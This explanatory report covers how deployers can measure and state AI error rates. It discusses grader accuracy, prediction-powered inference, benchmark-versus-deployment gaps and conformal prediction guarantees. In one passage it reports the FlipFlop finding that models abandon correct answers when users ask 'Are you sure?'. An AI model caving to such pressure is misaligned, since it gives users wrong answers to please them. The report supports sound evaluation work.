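For a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000, a grader's false alarms far outnumber the real errors. Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct outputs, and the product makes one error in 100,000 outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags about 8 of the 10 errors and about 1,000 correct outputs. A perfect product would also get about 1,000 flags. To subtract the false alarms accurately enough, the deployer would have to know their rate to within 1 in 100,000, which would require testing the grader on about 38 million outputs that people had already reviewed and found correct. Having people review 300,000 outputs directly would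 take far less work.

The grader is more useful if people check everything it flags. With 80% sensitivity, the deployer would need to run it on 375,000 outputs and have people check roughly 375 flags. If none turned out to be a real error, the bound on the error rate would be 1 in 100,000. The 80% figure is hard to verify because a product this accurate yields only about ten real errors per million outputs. The deployer would have to plant errors to measure sensitivity, and those may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader actually catches 40% of natural errors, the same result supports a bound of only 1 in 50,000.

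### How far to trust AI graders

A grader's accuracy can vary with the subject and the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. On maths questions, the AI grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one case, using a single correction for both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A deployer therefore can't safely apply the grader accuracy in a developer's system card to its own product.

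Measuring the grader takes human labels, and the deployer could instead use those labels to estimate the error rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the grader is worth having. They assumed that AI grading is free and unlimited and that the deployer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. For a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs, their formula implies these minimum accuracies:

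| Product's true error rate | Accuracy the grader needs to beat human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

So a good product needs a grader that is wrong less often than the product is. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes 68.34% of the time. Votes are partly a matter of taste, so graders should do better on facts, but OpenAI's grader agreed with people on only 75% of factual claims in the GPT-5 tests. Newer models are probably better graders, but a deployer would still have to measure how much better they are on its own outputs.

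Sometimes a deployer only needs to show that its error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the limit is 5% and the grader has the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity used above. People have labelled 1,000 outputs and found 50 wrong, and the grader has labelled another 10,000. If the product's error rate were exactly 5%, the grader would flag 4.95% of outputs. To keep the risk of passing a bad product at 5%, the test requires a flag rate below about 4.2%, which corresponds to a true error rate of about 4.0%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the measured error rate would have to be below about 3.9%, so the 10,000 AI labels add very little in this case.

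### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many AI ones. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives, the AI grader labels a large sample, people and the grader both label a small one, and the gap between them on the small sample corrects the figure from the large one:

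estimate = AI rate on large sample − (AI rate − human rate on small sample)

Suppose an AI grader flags 3.1% of 100,000 answers. On another 2,000, it flags 60 (3.0%) and people find errors in 50 (2.5%). The grader's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high on this second set, so the corrected estimate is 3.1% − 0.5%, or 2.6%. If the grader and the people disagreed about 30 of the 2,000 answers, the 95% interval is about ±0.55 percentage points, compared with ±0.68 from the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 1,100 more human labels.

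The gain depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. Here they disagreed on 1.5% of answers, which is less than the product's error rate. If they disagreed on 25%, the interval would grow to about ±2.2 points and the deployer would do better to ignore the grader. A later version, PPI++, gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. Fiedler found that it held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction as graders got worse.

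Both methods can fail if the human-labelled sample differs from the outputs the claim is about. Suppose a deployer builds its small sample so that half the answers are wrong, to study the grader's mistakes. The grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 40.5% of that sample, 9.5 points too few. If it flags 3% of the outputs the claim is about, adding 9.5 points gives an estimate of 12.5%, when the true error rate is 2.5%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works despite this kind of difference, as long as the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both samples. Fiedler's biology results suggest that deployers shouldn't assume it will.

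The simplest protection is to draw the human-labelled sample at random from the same outputs, rather than labelling only those that look suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that evaluators choose what to label without looking at earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

### A measured claim that a deployer could defend

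A deployer that sells an assistant for reading leases might write:

> Two lawyers checked a random sample of 2,000 of the 1.4 million answers that Lease Assistant 4.2 gave customers in September 2026 with document search on. They agreed that 50 answers (2.5%; 95% confidence interval 1.9% to 3.3%) contained at least one statement, serious or minor, that the lease contradicted or did not support. The sample leaves out the 6% of questions that the product declined to answer. The lawyers caught 46 of the 50 errors that we had planted in other answers.

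The sentence specifies the unit (an answer), what counts as an error and which severities are included. It gives the number of errors, the sample size and the interval, as well as how the deployer drew the sample and from what period. It also gives the product's version and settings, how abstentions were treated, who graded the answers and what share of errors they catch. Readers can use that share to adjust the rate. If the lawyers catch 92% of errors, the true rate is probably nearer 2.7%.

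The full claim is too long for an advertisement. The deployer could advertise that "about 1 answer in 40 contained an error when we checked in September" and link to the full claim. The past tense limits the advertised figure to September, because customers may ask different questions in October.

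## Does an error rate measured in tests hold in everyday use?

A deployer that hasn't audited its own product will often quote an error rate from somebody else's test, which may be a poor guide to what its customers will see. Published error rates for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more, and the model behind a product can change within weeks.

### What the 59%, 50%, 11% and 4% measure

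Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for many of them. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The 59% figure doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions wrong.

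Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the test behind these rates. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. The models can't search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the October 2026 version, defines the rate as:

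hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The error rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, as in the last row of the earlier SimpleQA table. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and was wrong on 11% of the other 42%, or about 4.6% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct answers can be worked out from its net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it was probably right at least as often as Opus 5.5.

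| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | probably 65% or more | probably 21% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Argon declined to answer about half the questions, so Opus 5.5 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the customer.

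The rate can also rise without any additional errors. A model that gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 10/50, or 20%, because the rate leaves out correct answers. If the model then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

None of these figures estimates how often a customer will see an error. Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions to be hard for leading models, and they warn that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models may not hold for other uses or for questions of different difficulty. A deployer could use the test to choose a model that abstains when it lacks the answer, but it shouldn't print the result on its product page as an error rate.

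### Several rates for one model

Published figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, vary widely. The first two rows below come from Jackson and colleagues, who tested the model at high reasoning effort. The next two are OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic figures, given earlier. AIgazine, a news site, reported the last two from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, which compared the new model with its predecessors.

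| Test of GPT-5 with reasoning | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions, no web search | wrong answers among questions it didn't get right | 81% |
| Hard factual questions, no web search | wrong answers among all questions | 49% |
| ChatGPT traffic with browsing, August 2025 | incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT traffic with browsing, August 2025 | responses with a major error | 4.8% |
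| Prompts resembling ChatGPT use, December 2025 | incorrect claims | 1.1% |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT use, December 2025 | responses with a major error | 7.3% |

The tests at the top and bottom of the table are so different that the gap between their results isn't surprising. The gap between OpenAI's own two tests is harder to explain, because both aimed to represent ordinary ChatGPT use. From one to the other, the error rate per claim fell by three quarters while the rate per response rose by half. Different prompts, a different grader and a different definition of "major" probably explain this in some combination, but the figures alone don't show which of them mattered.

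The rate also depended on which model answered. In the August chart, 11.6% of responses from gpt-5-main, the faster model in the GPT-5 family, had a major error, more than twice the rate for the reasoning model. The rates for the older o3 and GPT-4o were 22.0% and 20.6%. Someone using ChatGPT that month could have received answers from any of these models.

Even a single test of a single model can produce unstable figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the figure changed to 2% a few hours later and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Noise of that size matters little for a score of 80%, but it can be as large as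 an error rate of 2% or 4%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

The announcement also stated that each score was the highest across all levels of reasoning effort. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because they cover the vast majority of usage. The highest score across all levels is therefore likely to come from a setting that most users don't choose.

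Two tests can give very different error rates and still show the same model to be better. On OpenAI's test, the error rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On AA-Omniscience, it fell from 92% to 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A deployer therefore has better grounds for claiming that a new model reduces errors than for claiming that either test's error rate will hold for its customers.

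### Tests of finished products

Testing a whole product, including its search engine and instructions, comes closer to what customers experience. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check the accuracy of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

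"Accurate" here means that the overview answered the question correctly. It might still contain a false statement about something else. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gave a fuller breakdown for the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could fully assess in February:

- 9% gave the wrong answer.
- 52% gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support.
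- 39% gave the right answer and had support for every claim.

The same set of answers has an error rate of 9% or 61%, depending on whether an unsupported claim counts as an error. About a third of the individual claims were unsupported.

The 1,609 overviews are also not a random sample, because Oumi kept only those whose citations all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. Overviews that cite their sources less precisely may have a different error rate.

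Google objected that Oumi used one AI to grade another and that the questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark containing mistakes. Google's most serious objection was that people don't search for the things Oumi asked about. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions partly because they made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so ordinary searches may well be easier to answer. They may also be harder, because a question about a symptom, for example, doesn't have one indisputable answer, as SimpleQA questions must.

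Webb responded to concerns about mistakes in the benchmark by saying that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about 3% on a version Google had corrected. A 3-point change would have little effect on the 91% accuracy rate, but it would be a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi used AI graders and checked them by hand, in one case on only 25 accurate overviews. If those 25 were independent and the grader made no mistakes on them, it could still be wrong about as many as 11% of accurate overviews.

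The newspaper multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate doesn't follow, because it applies a rate for deliberately tricky questions to all searches and, as Ortiz notes, not every search produces an overview. The real number could still be very large.

A test of news answers produced a much higher figure. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, wrote that assistants misrepresented news content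 in 45% of cases, but that figure includes significant problems of any kind. The 20% is closest to what a customer would understand as an error rate. The study tested free versions of the assistants from mid-2025, several model generations ago.

LexisNexis advertised linked legal citations that were free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

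LexisNexis's claim may have been literally true, because a link can lead to a real case even when the sentence beside it misdescribes what the court decided. Lawyers need both the link and the description to be right. The measured rates are now out of date because the products have changed since 2024. They also never represented ordinary legal work, because the researchers included some questions that rested on false premises.

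### Why the rate moves

This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. The simplest form is a change of subject. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it was right 53% of the time on general text. The same shift can undermine a conformal guarantee. Specialist topics can also change which product is best. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies, so a deployer can't assume that the model with the best overall score will be the best at tax law.

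Everyday conversations are also longer than most tests. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on tasks they could do from a single complete instruction, but revealed the instruction piece by piece over several turns, as people often do. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess the missing details early and stick to their guesses. Newer models may do better, but a deployer who tests only single questions has no evidence about error rates later in a conversation.

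Users also challenge the answers they get. In the 2023 *FlipFlop* study, Laban and colleagues questioned ten models' answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The experiment is old, but the effect still matters for a promised error rate because a customer who doubts a correct answer may talk the product into a wrong one. A test that scores only the first answer would miss that error.

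Web search and document search reduce errors but also introduce new ones. According to the Miami Herald's reprint, in Google's own test Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, roughly three times the rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews. Sometimes the search finds poor pages. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview said 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three sources was a Facebook post that didn't give a date, and another was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Other times the search finds the right page and the model misreads it. An overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

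People can also plant false information for the search to find. A BBC podcaster published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and a day later Google's answer repeated the claim. A test won't measure errors like this if nobody has an interest in manipulating the answers to its questions. These errors matter most for a deployer whose product answers questions such as "Which is the best accountant in Leeds?"

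### When the model changes under the same name

A company may change its model without customers noticing. OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the 3 October version. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The change is small, but if OpenAI used all of SimpleQA's questions, it is probably not due to chance alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents another such update, made in October to two models that kept their names.

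A measured error rate can quickly go out of date when a product switches models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Argon was the model with the 4% hallucination rate, so that figure, if quoted for the app in October, was out of date by 19 November. A newer model can also have a higher rate, as happened from Argon to Carbon and from GPT-6 Astra (50%) to GPT-6.2 Astra (59%).

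An update can improve one error rate and worsen another. Oumi compared Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on 158 searches for which it had usable overviews from both. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but answers that were correct and fully supported also fell, from 52% to 38%. (The newspaper reported that the unsupported share of *correct* answers rose from 37% to 56%, but those figures match Webb's shares of all 158 answers. The shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.) If Google had promised that the February update would reduce errors, whether it kept that promise would have depended on which errors it meant.

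Longer answers can have a similar effect. The newsletter writer karozieminski reported from the GPT-5.5 system card that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by about 23% per claim but only 3% per response, because each answer contained more facts.

### What monitoring after release can show

Because error rates in tests are such a poor guide to everyday use, a deployer that wants to make a claim about everyday use has to collect data from it. The easiest source is users' complaints, but most errors never lead to one. One man caught the error when Google's overview said the wrestler Hulk Hogan had not died, because he had just read a news story about Hogan's widow. Few people who read the incorrect statement that the Marley museum opened in 1987 would have had reason to doubt it.

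The invented lease assistant gave 1.4 million answers in a month. If 2.5% contained an error, there were 35,000 bad answers. If users flagged 350 of them, a rate based on complaints would be 0.025%, a hundred times too low. The deployer can't correct this by scaling up the number of complaints. If it checked a random sample of answers and found 50 errors, one of which users had flagged, the share of errors that users flag could plausibly be anything from 0.4% to 10%, so 350 complaints could mean anything from 3,300 to 99,000 errors. Complaints are useful for finding kinds of error that nobody had thought to test for, but a fall in complaints may only mean that users have stopped checking the answers.

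A random sample of real answers avoids this problem, as long as reviewers can determine the right answer. They can check an answer about a lease by reading the lease. For advice about chest pain, the conversation may not contain enough information to judge the answer, and reviewers can't tell from the log whether the user followed it. Deployers may also have to leave out customers who haven't agreed to let anyone read their conversations, and those customers may ask about more sensitive things.

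Monitoring is slow to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has doubled from 2.5% to 5%, a deployer needs to check about 900 answers from before the change and 900 from after it. At 50 answers a week, the second batch alone would take 18 weeks, whereas Google released four models in seven weeks. If the developer offers dated versions of a model, the deployer can do better by staying on one version and testing the next on recent customer questions before switching.

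OpenAI has tried something similar on a larger scale. gentic.news reported that the company's researchers took 1.3 million anonymised conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and had an unreleased model rewrite the next response in each. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions of how it would misbehave before seeing any data from its use. Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem of unrealistic questions. But it can't show how users would have replied to the new model's answer, so it may miss errors that build up over later turns. It also includes no questions about later events.

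Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that outside researchers can test AI Overviews only through the ordinary search page, as Oumi did, because such products usually don't give researchers more controlled access. Outsiders can therefore choose their own questions and check the answers, but only the deployer, or an auditor it lets in, can draw a random sample of what customers asked.

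## What does conformal prediction guarantee about generated text?

Conformal prediction lets a deployer choose a target error rate, such as no more than 1 answer in 10 with a false claim, instead of accepting whatever rate testing finds. The deployer then uses checked examples to work out how much the product must withhold to meet the target. The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, so it suits a deployer that rents its model from a developer. The guarantee has a short proof, but it covers an average over many questions, and the product usually meets the target by deleting text or declining to answer.

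### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is easiest to follow when the possible answers form a fixed list. Suppose a product reads customers' emails and suggests which of 12 departments should handle each one. The model gives each department a probability, and the deployer wants the product to show a short list that includes the right department at least 90% of the time.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for split conformal prediction, the most widely used version:

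1. Collect n emails that played no part in training the model and whose correct departments are known. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each email as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct department. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose α, the share of failures to tolerate (here 0.1). Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up".
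4. For a new email, list every department whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration emails, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the product lists every department with a probability of at least 15%. An easy email might get a list of one department and a confusing one a list of four. The guarantee is:

P(the list contains the correct department) ≥ 1 − α

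The proof adds the score of the new email's correct department, which is not yet known, to the 99 calibration scores, making 100. It assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the probabilities staying the same however the examples are reordered. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The correct department is on the list exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when it takes one of the lowest 90 places. The chance of that is 90/100.

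For other values of n and α, the chance is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

The formula has n + 1 in it because the new email takes a place in the ranking too. This also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight emails and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the product has to list all 12 departments. To avoid this, a deployer needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 9 for a 10% failure rate, 99 for 1% and 99,999 for 1 in 100,000.

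The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the scores were random noise, the product would list about 11 of the 12 departments, picked at random, and still meet the 90% target. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the choice of score the single most important decision in using the method, because a poor score gives lists too long to be informative.

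### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

A chatbot can't list every possible answer to a question. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, get around this by making the answer less specific. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" could be false even if "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true, and an answer that makes no claims can't be false. Deleting claims can therefore make an answer more likely to be true, just as adding departments to the list can make it more likely to include the right one.

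Their method, conformal factuality, calibrates the product as follows:

1. Generate a response to each calibration prompt and split it into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. Have people mark each claim as true or false.
4. Find the highest score that any false claim in the response received. Deleting every claim with that score or a lower one would leave only true claims, so this is the response's own threshold. If the response has no false claims, its threshold is zero.
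5. Sort these thresholds and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the product's threshold.

In use, the product splits each new response into claims, scores them and shows only those that score above the threshold. Nobody has to check the new claims.

Take an invented product that writes company profiles, with nine calibration responses and α = 0.2. In one of the nine, the claims scored 0.95 (true), 0.88 (true), 0.57 (false), 0.50 (true) and 0.20 (false). This response's threshold is 0.57. Applying it would also delete the true claim that scored 0.50. Suppose that the nine thresholds, in order, are:

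0, 0.12, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.57, 0.64, 0.91

Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the product uses the eighth smallest, 0.64. A customer then asks about a furniture company, and the model produces five claims:

| Claim | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes office furniture | 0.97 | yes |
| Its headquarters are in Leeds | 0.90 | yes |
| Its founders started it in 1998 | 0.71 | yes |
| It employs about 400 people | 0.60 | no |
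| It bought a rival in 2019 | 0.35 | no |

The customer sees the first three claims. All of them are true if the new response's unknown threshold is no higher than 0.64. The chance of this is at least 8 in 10, by the same ranking argument as before. The customer may still see a wrong founding date or miss a correct number of employees.

With a stricter target, the filter deletes more claims. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.91, and the filter keeps only the claim about office furniture. At α = 0.05 the threshold would be the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine, so the product has to delete everything. If the product already meets the target without a filter, the threshold will usually be zero and the filter will delete nothing.

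The guarantee applies to whole responses. At α = 0.2, at least 80% of responses should contain no false claims, which is much more demanding than 80% of claims being true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) states the guarantee in the same form for products that answer from retrieved documents.

"True" here means whatever the people marking the claims took it to mean. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the proof works for any such standard, including an automatic fact-checker's verdicts. A deployer that calibrates with an AI grader therefore gets a guarantee about what that grader would accept, whether or not the grader is right.

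### The original experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labeled the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in the labels that crowd workers produced for earlier studies. Claims they judged subjective counted as correct, and claims they couldn't verify counted as errors. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many supported it.

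| Prompts | Responses with no false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 95% | at least a tenth |

The paper links deleting a tenth of the output to a gain of about 15 points on the maths problems, so going from 75% to 95% probably required deleting more.

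These are early results from a small test of an old model. With 50 prompts, the 95% interval around the starting figure of 30% runs from 19% to 44%. A current model would start from a different error rate, and a deployer would have to measure how many claims the filter would remove from its own product's output. The experiments do show that confidence scores can be good enough to make the method practical. The filter would have reached the same targets with random scores, but only by deleting far more claims.

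The published examples show what filtering removes more clearly than the percentages do. GPT-4's biography of Zelma Wilson covered her work on solar energy, two of her buildings and her support for women in architecture. After filtering, it read "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." Filtering replaced a biography of a Colombian high jumper with a suggestion to use a search engine. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people with that name and noted that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only a blues guitarist. Each remaining claim was true, but a user who wanted another John Estes would no longer have any sign that the answer was about the wrong man.

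In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i, the square root of −1. It got one of them wrong and gave the answer 3i instead of i. The filter removed the wrong step and the final answer, leaving two correct steps. These might help a student, but not somebody who only wanted the answer.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 joined the claims that survived filtering into prose. The proof assumes that this step neither adds nor removes a claim, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that having a language model repair the text can bring fabricated claims back. In one output, GPT-4 wrote that the basketball player Donovan Mitchell "is a person" in the middle of a sentence about when a team drafted him. The phrase was harmless and probably came from a claim that GPT-4 had split off earlier. A deployer can avoid the risk by showing the surviving claims as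 a plain list, though most customers would find a list less pleasant to read than prose.

### Guarantees about other things

Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to other kinds of output. A deployer could describe each result below as "90% guaranteed", but the guarantees cover different failures.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gives the user several candidate answers. The system samples responses one at a time, discards any that score too low or are too similar to one it has already kept, and stops when its confidence in the whole set is high enough. Calibration determines all three cut-offs. The guarantee is that at least one answer in the set is acceptable for, say, 90% of prompts, but the other answers can all be wrong.

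The paper illustrates this with a simplified version in which each response has the same independent chance of being acceptable. If that chance is 30%, the system needs seven responses to have at least a 90% chance of including an acceptable one, since 1 − 0.7^7 is about 92%. On average, about two of the seven would be acceptable. A radiologist choosing between draft reports could probably pick out a good one, but a customer who asked because they didn't know the answer could not.

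The guarantee also depends on what counts as acceptable. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. For news summaries, they required only enough overlap in wording with a human-written summary, so an acceptable summary could still contain an error.

Conformal risk control deals with failures that come in degrees, such as the share of an answer's claims that are false. The deployer defines a loss for each answer, with a maximum possible value B, and picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

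n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. With 99 calibration answers, a target α of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, the average loss on the calibration set must be no more than about 4.04%.

A bound on the average share of false claims limits errors per claim rather than per answer, so it allows far more wrong answers than conformal factuality does at the same α.

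The rule also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss, and the share of false claims among those shown can break this condition. Suppose an answer has one false claim that scored 0.9 and three true claims that scored 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 deletes the true claims and raises the false share from 25% to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when the condition fails, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. This matters because researchers want to control this share, as *IntroConformal* (2026) tries to do for answers about images.

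*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a way to restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This can force the product to delete more text.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies risk control to a product that either gives a whole answer or says "I don't know". In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro answered each question and then generated ten more responses. The confidence score depended on how many of the ten matched the original answer. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention.

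So α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the product declined. Suppose α is 5% and the product declines 80 questions out of 100. It could get 5 of the other 20 wrong and still meet the target, even though a quarter of the answers customers saw would be wrong. The error rate among the answers given can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the simple rule's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

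If the model gives the same wrong answer every time on more than 5% of questions, no threshold can separate those answers from correct ones, and the product can meet a 5% error target only by declining nearly every question.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also had to allow for mistakes by the automatic grader that compared answers with the reference. On a dataset with longer answers, they tuned the grader on 100 examples they had checked by hand, and concluded that the measured error rate could be, on average, up to 5 percentage points below the true rate. A measured rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of 10%.

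| Method | What the customer sees | What α limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | a shortened answer | share of questions that get an answer with any false claim |
| Conformal language modeling | several candidate answers | share of questions for which no candidate is acceptable |
| Conformal risk control, applied to claims | a shortened answer | average share of false claims |
| Conformal abstention | an answer or "I don't know" | share of all questions that get a wrong answer |

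### What one calibration run delivers

The 90% in the basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. If a thousand deployers each collected their own 99 examples, their products would succeed about 90% of the time on average, but some would do better than others. A deployer usually calibrates once, then uses the same threshold on a very large number of answers, and cannot know whether its calibration set was a lucky one.

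Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the success rate that a single calibration run achieves. If no scores tie, it is:

achieved rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the coverage follows Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. There is a 46% chance that the deployer's threshold gives coverage below 90%, and a 6% chance that it gives coverage below 85%.

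With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the achieved rate falls to about 1 percentage point. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that the rate then has about a 96% chance of being between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

Small calibration sets give much less predictable results. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, calibrating on 25 and testing on the rest. The results were very close to the targets on average, but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of this variation came from testing on only 25 responses, but even with unlimited test data, the Beta formula gives a standard deviation of 7.6 points for an 80% target.

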